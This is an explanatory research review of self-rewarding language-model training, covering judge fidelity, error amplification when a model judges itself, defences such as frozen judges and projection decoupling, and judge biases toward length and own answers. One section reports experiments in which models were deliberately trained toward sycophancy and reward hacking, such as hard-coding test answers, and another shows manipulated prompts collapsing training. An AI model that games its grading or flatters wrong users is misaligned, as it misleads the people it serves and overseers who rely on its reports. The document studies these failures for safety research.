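A model that judges its own answers uses the same weights to answer and to judge, so training on a wrong verdict can change its later verdicts as well as its answers. If the next round's labels get worse as a result, a small error can grow. Several self-rewarding runs stalled or got worse after two or three rounds, but those experiments couldn't show whether the judge was the cause. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving a model a known share of wrong labels and comparing a judge that kept changing with a fixed one.

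### Self-reward fidelity

Zhu and colleagues define *self-reward fidelity* as the agreement between the model's scores for its current answers and an outside judge's scores for the same answers. If $r$ is the model's score and $o$ is the outside judge's, both between 0 and 1, the fidelity is

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[1-|o(x,y)-r(x,y)|\big]$$

With yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity is the share of answers on which the two agree. The answers come from the current policy, so fidelity can change even if the judge doesn't. This also makes fidelity more relevant to training than accuracy on stored pairs, which was a poor guide for the weak teachers that failed on a policy's new answers.

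In the main task, a model answers questions from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and labels each of its own answers safe or unsafe. GPT-5 is the outside judge. Training follows the usual self-rewarding loop, with five answers per prompt. Answer quality is the share of answers that GPT-5 accepts.

### Flipping the labels

Llama-3.1-8B started with a fidelity of 84.8%. Zhu and colleagues lowered it by flipping a chosen share of the labels that agreed with GPT-5's. For example, flipping 15% of them leaves a fidelity of $0.848 \times 0.85 = 72.1\%$. They could also raise fidelity by correcting some of the wrong labels.

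With no labels flipped, answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds, and with enough corrections it reached 95.6%. The gain shrank to 0.3 points at an initial fidelity of 80.6%. Quality fell by 6.1 points at 76.3% fidelity and by 13.3 points at 72.1%. Flipping 80% of the correct labels reduced fidelity to 17.0% and quality to 11.6%.

The collapse at 17.0% isn't surprising, since most of the labels trained the model to prefer the wrong answer. The fall at 72.1% is harder to explain, because most of those labels were still right.

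### The same mistakes with a frozen judge

To find out where the damage came from, Zhu and colleagues trained two copies of the model. In the first round, both copies used the same prompts, answers and flipped labels, so they made essentially the same update. The flipping then stopped. From the second round on, one copy judged its answers with its current weights, while the other used the saved weights of the original model. Both copies kept writing new answers and training on them.

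The table gives changes in answer quality, in percentage points. The first-round figures come from subtracting the later change from the total.

| Initial fidelity | First round, shared | Rounds 2 and 3, moving judge | Rounds 2 and 3, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | 0.1 or less either way |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | 0.1 or less either way |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

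At 76.3%, training on the flipped labels improved the answers slightly. The answers got worse over the next two rounds, when no labels were flipped. The first update must have made the model a worse judge, so training on its own labels then made its answers worse. When the judge was frozen, the answers got almost no worse after the same first update.

This is the clearest evidence so far that sharing weights between the writer and the judge can amplify mistakes. It doesn't show that freezing the judge helps if the judge is bad to begin with. The frozen judge was the original model, which had never trained on the flipped labels, so its labels from the second round on were much better than those from the first. A bad frozen judge would repeat its mistakes in every round, and a policy can also over-optimise against a separate judge, as happened in Google DeepMind's experiments. But OSP's policies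 did well with a frozen judge that agreed with people on only 57% of pairs, so a weak frozen judge isn't always harmful.

Freezing the judge makes little difference when the labels are good. With no labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B finished at 92.2% with a moving judge and 91.5% with a frozen one. SELF-JUDGE also found only a small difference, though in favour of the frozen judge.

A model can also be unreliable enough to collapse without any interference. Llama-3.2-3B started with a fidelity of 71.8%, and three ordinary rounds of self-rewarding cut its answer quality from 88.6% to 45.4%. Correcting 30% of its wrong labels raised the initial fidelity to about 80% and let quality improve for a round or two. Zhu and colleagues stress that the point at which training starts to fail depends on the model and the task, so 80% isn't a general threshold.

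### What fidelity can miss

Fidelity is a raw agreement rate, so it can be high even for a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones. When 89.9% of answers are safe, a judge that calls everything safe agrees with GPT-5 on 89.9% of them. Llama-3.1-8B's initial fidelity was lower, at 84.8%.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, show how much difference this makes. They compared the raw agreement of 21 judge models with Cohen's $\kappa$, which corrects for chance:

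$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from how often each side gives each verdict. A judge that always gives the same verdict has a $\kappa$ of 0. On MT-Bench, a judge with 85% raw agreement with people had a $\kappa$ of only about 0.48.

If a judge accepted every answer, its fidelity would equal answer quality. The two are close at the end of many of Zhu and colleagues' runs. After three ordinary rounds, fidelity and answer quality were 91.1% and 92.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, 90.1% and 90.1% for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 44.4% and 45.4% for the collapsed Llama-3.2-3B. Llama-3.1-8B's fidelity rose from 84.8% to 91.1%, but this may be because it stopped calling many answers unsafe, not because it became a better judge. Zhu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about their longest damaging runs, in which the two numbers also converged.

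Fidelity is still a useful warning sign, and estimating it takes few outside labels. With 32 labels, estimates averaged 90.5% for a healthy run (standard deviation 3.0 points) and 73.3% for a damaged run (standard deviation 4.3 points). Reporting $\kappa$ alongside fidelity would show whether the judge was still distinguishing between answers.

### Limiting how far an update can change the judge

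Zhu and colleagues explain the feedback in terms of gradients. Let $L_J$ be a loss that is low when the model judges well, and let $g$ be the gradient that trains its answers. A small step of size $\eta$ changes $L_J$ by about

$$-\eta\,\langle \nabla L_J,\, g\rangle$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning to answer better also improves the judging. If wrong labels make $g$ point against $\nabla L_J$, the same step makes the judging worse. This explains only one step, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that the errors must build up over many rounds.

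Their remedy, Projection Decoupling Defense, limits how much each update can change the model's verdicts:

1. Before training, the model answers 16 questions. These question–answer pairs stay fixed and serve as probes.
2. At the start of each round, the method takes the difference between the log-probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" for each probe, and calculates its gradient with respect to the model's weights. This gives up to 16 directions in which a change of weights alters the verdicts.
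3. During training, the method removes half of the part of each update that lies along those directions.

If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions, and $\Delta$ is the update that DPO would make, the weights instead change by

$$\Delta - \alpha\,QQ^\top\Delta, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

To a linear approximation, this halves the update's effect on the 16 verdicts and leaves the rest of the update unchanged. It needs no outside labels and adds about 2.4% to the training time.

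Zhu and colleagues also found that manipulating only the training prompts could make self-rewarding collapse, and they used this to test the defence. Llama-3.1-8B's answer quality started at 89.9%, and the table gives its final quality.

| | Ordinary prompts | Manipulated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Moving judge | 92.2% | 74.5% |
| Moving judge with the defence | 91.9% | 85.2% |
| Frozen judge | 91.5% | 87.7% |

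The choice of which directions to remove matters. With manipulated prompts, shrinking the updates to the same size without changing their direction gave 79.4%, and removing random directions gave 79.9%. With ordinary prompts, Llama-3.2-3B fell to 84.4% with the defence and to 45.4% without it.

The defence can't distinguish changes that improve the judge from changes that make it worse. Zhu and colleagues checked the parts of the updates that the defence removed against outside labels. Under manipulated prompts, about 76% of the removed parts would have made the judge worse. Under ordinary prompts, 45% would have improved it and 40% would have made it worse.

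Freezing the judge is simpler than the defence and did about as well. It was ahead on Llama-3.1-8B with manipulated prompts and slightly behind on Qwen-2.5-7B (79.4% against 81.7%). These figures come from single runs, so they don't show which method is better. The defence makes most sense when there is reason to expect the judge to improve during training, because a frozen judge can't.

### CREAM: checking the ranking against the previous model's

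Another approach is to leave the judge free to change but train less confidently on its labels when they seem unreliable. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, estimate reliability from whether successive versions of the model agree. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes five answers to each prompt and ranks them by the implicit reward, the log-ratio that DICE also uses.
2. The previous round's model ranks the same answers.
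3. The method calculates $C$, the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all the prompts. (This is a rescaled version of Kendall's $\tau$, a standard measure of agreement between rankings.)
4. The best and worst answers form a preference pair, and the model trains on both possible labels for it, weighted by $C$:

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)$$

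Five answers form ten pairs, so if the two models agree on eight of them, $C$ is 0.8 for that prompt. The loss is the same as OSP's soft loss with $C$ as the label. CREAM averages $C$ over all the prompts, so every pair in a round gets the same soft label. The method can therefore respond to a round of unreliable rankings but can't identify which pairs are doubtful.

Wang and colleagues tested CREAM on five sets of questions covering science, common sense and school maths. The table gives average accuracy after two rounds of preference training.

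| | Before self-training | Ordinary self-rewarding | CREAM | Outside reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 80.24% | 80.71% | 83.37% | 82.12% |
| Llama-2 | 49.35% | 40.08% | 50.51% | 59.35% |

Here "ordinary self-rewarding" also uses the log-ratio, because models of this size (about 7 billion parameters) did worse with a prompted judge. CREAM clearly helped Llama-3, where it beat an outside reward model that could also use the correct answers to the training questions. On Llama-2, CREAM mostly prevented damage, while the outside reward model improved accuracy by ten points. A consistency check can discard some bad information but can't supply information that a weak judge lacks.

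The rankings also became much more stable. With ordinary self-rewarding, successive Llama-3 models ranked only 39% and then 46% of pairs the same way, less than two random rankings would. With CREAM, the figures were 73% and then 92%. Part of this increase may reflect gentler training, since a model that changes less will agree more with its previous version. Accuracy improved less than agreement, and CREAM's rankings matched the reference labels at most 70% of the time.

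In Zhu and colleagues' 2026 tests, CREAM slowed the collapse but didn't prevent it. With ordinary prompts, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 88.6% to 56.4% under CREAM and to 45.4% under ordinary self-rewarding. With manipulated prompts, CREAM did better than ordinary self-rewarding in all eight comparisons, but in one of them Qwen-2.5-7B still fell from 86.6% to 58.7%. Successive models share most of their weights, so they probably share many mistakes, and CREAM can't detect a mistake that both models make.

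Two different ways of judging might be less likely to make the same mistake. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared a model's prompted verdicts with its own log-ratios. During self-rewarding training of Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on about half of the pairs, as would be expected by chance. Both were more accurate on the pairs where they agreed. Their method trains the two to agree and runs DPO only on pairs where they do. It raised the model's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 10.8% to 24.9% over three rounds, while ordinary self-rewarding left it almost unchanged.

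### When consistency preserves a fault

Training a model to be consistent can make a fault more common if the fault is already consistent. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied this at the UK AI Security Institute. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults, which gave them 108 deliberately flawed models:

- *Sycophancy*: the model agrees with users who are wrong. A user might suggest that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, and the model confirms it. (It is 6.)
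- *Reward hacking*: the model games its grading, for example by hard-coding the answers to a program's tests.
- *Emergent misalignment*: the model misbehaves widely after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice.
- *Spurious correlations*: the model relies on a misleading cue, such as treating any restaurant review that mentions ambience as favourable.

They then trained these models further with seven methods that encourage consistency, including a version of self-rewarding. The table gives the share of runs across all the methods in which the fault became less common.

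| Fault | Runs in which it decreased |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Spurious correlations | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

Africa and Mani think the difference depends on how stable the fault is. Sycophantic answers nearly all followed the same pattern of agreement and praise, so training on them reinforced that pattern. Reward-hacking answers varied much more, and training on a sample of them tended to weaken the behaviour.

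Their version of self-rewarding, unlike Yuan and colleagues' loop, makes no preference pairs. The model writes a single answer to each prompt, scores it from 0 to 5, and then fine-tunes on the answer with the score placed before it. This increased sycophancy by an average of 6.0 percentage points. Training on single answers without scores changed it by −0.7 points, so the scores seem to matter, perhaps because they teach the model to associate agreement with a high score. Because the method uses no pairs, this result is weak evidence of what DPO on self-judged answers would do.

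The entrenchment isn't specific to self-judging. Using an outside reward model to choose among a model's answers also increased sycophancy and reduced both reward hacking and emergent misalignment.

In the Llama 3.1 models, consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 points on average when the flawed model came from a base model, but changed it by only −0.2 points when it came from an instruction-tuned one. This is reassuring for systems such as SERL and SAO, which start from finished chat models. However, reward hacking tended to increase in the 70-billion-parameter models. Africa and Mani ran each of those experiments only once and treat them as exploratory. They also induced all the faults artificially, and faults that arise in ordinary training may behave differently.

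### A guarantee of confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* seems more optimistic, because it proves that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor starting model. The proof applies to the log-probability reward described earlier, not to a prompted verdict, and it uses an unusual definition of failure.

Let $y_T^*$ be the model's most likely answer to a prompt after $T$ rounds. Training fails on that prompt if the model gives $y_T^*$ a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of prompts on which training fails is at most

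$$B\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt c}+\sqrt{\kappa_0}\;s^{\,T-1}\right),\qquad B=\frac{1}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n},\qquad s=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}$$

$n$ is the number of answer pairs per round. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives to its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that answer and the runner-up. $\kappa_0$ is the average reciprocal of the probability that the starting model gives to its most likely answer. It is large when the starting model gives its most likely answers low probability, but the second term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

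Despite the exponential improvement, more rounds can reduce the bound by at most half. This is because $c$ also covers the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$ and the second term is never larger than the first. The bound depends mostly on the assumption that the model never becomes too unsure on any prompt.

More importantly, the theorem concerns the model's confidence, not the correctness of its answers. A model that gives 99% of its probability to a wrong answer counts as a success. So does a model that grows more certain that it should agree with the user, which makes the guarantee compatible with Africa and Mani's results. The proof gives a reason to expect self-rewarding to settle down, but whether it settles on good answers depends on what the model already tends to say.

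### A preference for length

A judge that likes long answers is a practical example of a consistent error. When Zhou and colleagues ran ordinary self-rewarding on Mistral-7B-Instruct, with the model scoring its own answers, they got these results on AlpacaEval:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 16.1% | 26.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 23.5% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 24.0% |
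| Average length (characters) | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |

The raw win rate rose in every round, but the length-controlled win rate rose only in the first round and then lost nearly all of that gain, while the model's answers kept getting longer.

Recent studies disagree about how strongly current judges prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between two answers on MT-Bench, and found it was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which included models released as recently as March 2026. This is surprisingly low, because people tend to prefer longer answers, so a judge that agrees with them should show some correlation. The result also comes from a single judging prompt.

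*Judging the Judges* (2026) used a more direct test, comparing answers with lengthened versions. On a scale where 0 is neutral, the Gemini and Llama judges favoured the longer version by 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version at −0.12. When the longer answer really was more complete, all the judges usually chose it. This test is more relevant to self-training because a policy can easily learn to add padding if its judge rewards it. Even a weak preference can have a large effect when it influences thousands of labels each round.

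### A preference for its own answers

Judges may also favour their own text. This bias is difficult to measure because a good model's answers may actually be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures self-preference as the score a model gives its own answer minus a reference judgement of that answer's quality.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found that even this overstates a judge's bias towards its own answers. A model tends to answer badly when it finds a question hard, and it will probably find other answers to that question hard to judge too. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, replaced it with an equally poor answer from a third model, and counted only the judge's extra preference for its own answer as bias.

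| Judge, on AlpacaEval | Preference for its own worse answer | Extra preference compared with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

Across all their experiments, uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. But some bias remained, and among the Qwen models in the table this remaining bias grew with model size, even though the larger models chose their own worse answers less often.

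In most self-judging systems, the same model writes both answers in a pair, so a bias towards its own text can't favour one model over another, though it could still favour the answer more typical of that model. The bias matters more when the answers come from different models. Temporal Self-Rewarding, for example, compares the current model's answers with the original model's.

### When the benchmark has the same preferences

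A benchmark can miss biases that its judge shares with the judge used in training. If both judges favour long answers, padding counts as an improvement. Self-preference carries the same risk when the same model, or a closely related one, is the judge in both training and the benchmark.

Length is the easier problem, because it is simple to measure and AlpacaEval has a correction for it. No comparable correction exists for a shared taste in style or a shared factual error. A benchmark judge can also be very consistent and still biased. In Norman and colleagues' tests of 21 judges, Qwen3-8B gave nearly the same verdicts when it judged the same pairs again, with a reliability above 0.95, yet it had the strongest position bias, favouring one position about 69% of the time.

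The best check is to score the same answers with a judge from a different model family that had no part in the training. Zhu and colleagues did this for one of their collapsing runs, in which they trained Qwen-2.5-7B on manipulated prompts. When they replaced GPT-5 with Qwen3Guard, a small model built to classify unsafe text, the measured quality of the final answers changed by at most one point. Qwen3Guard belongs to the same family as the policy and GPT-5 doesn't, but both classified only about half of the answers as safe.
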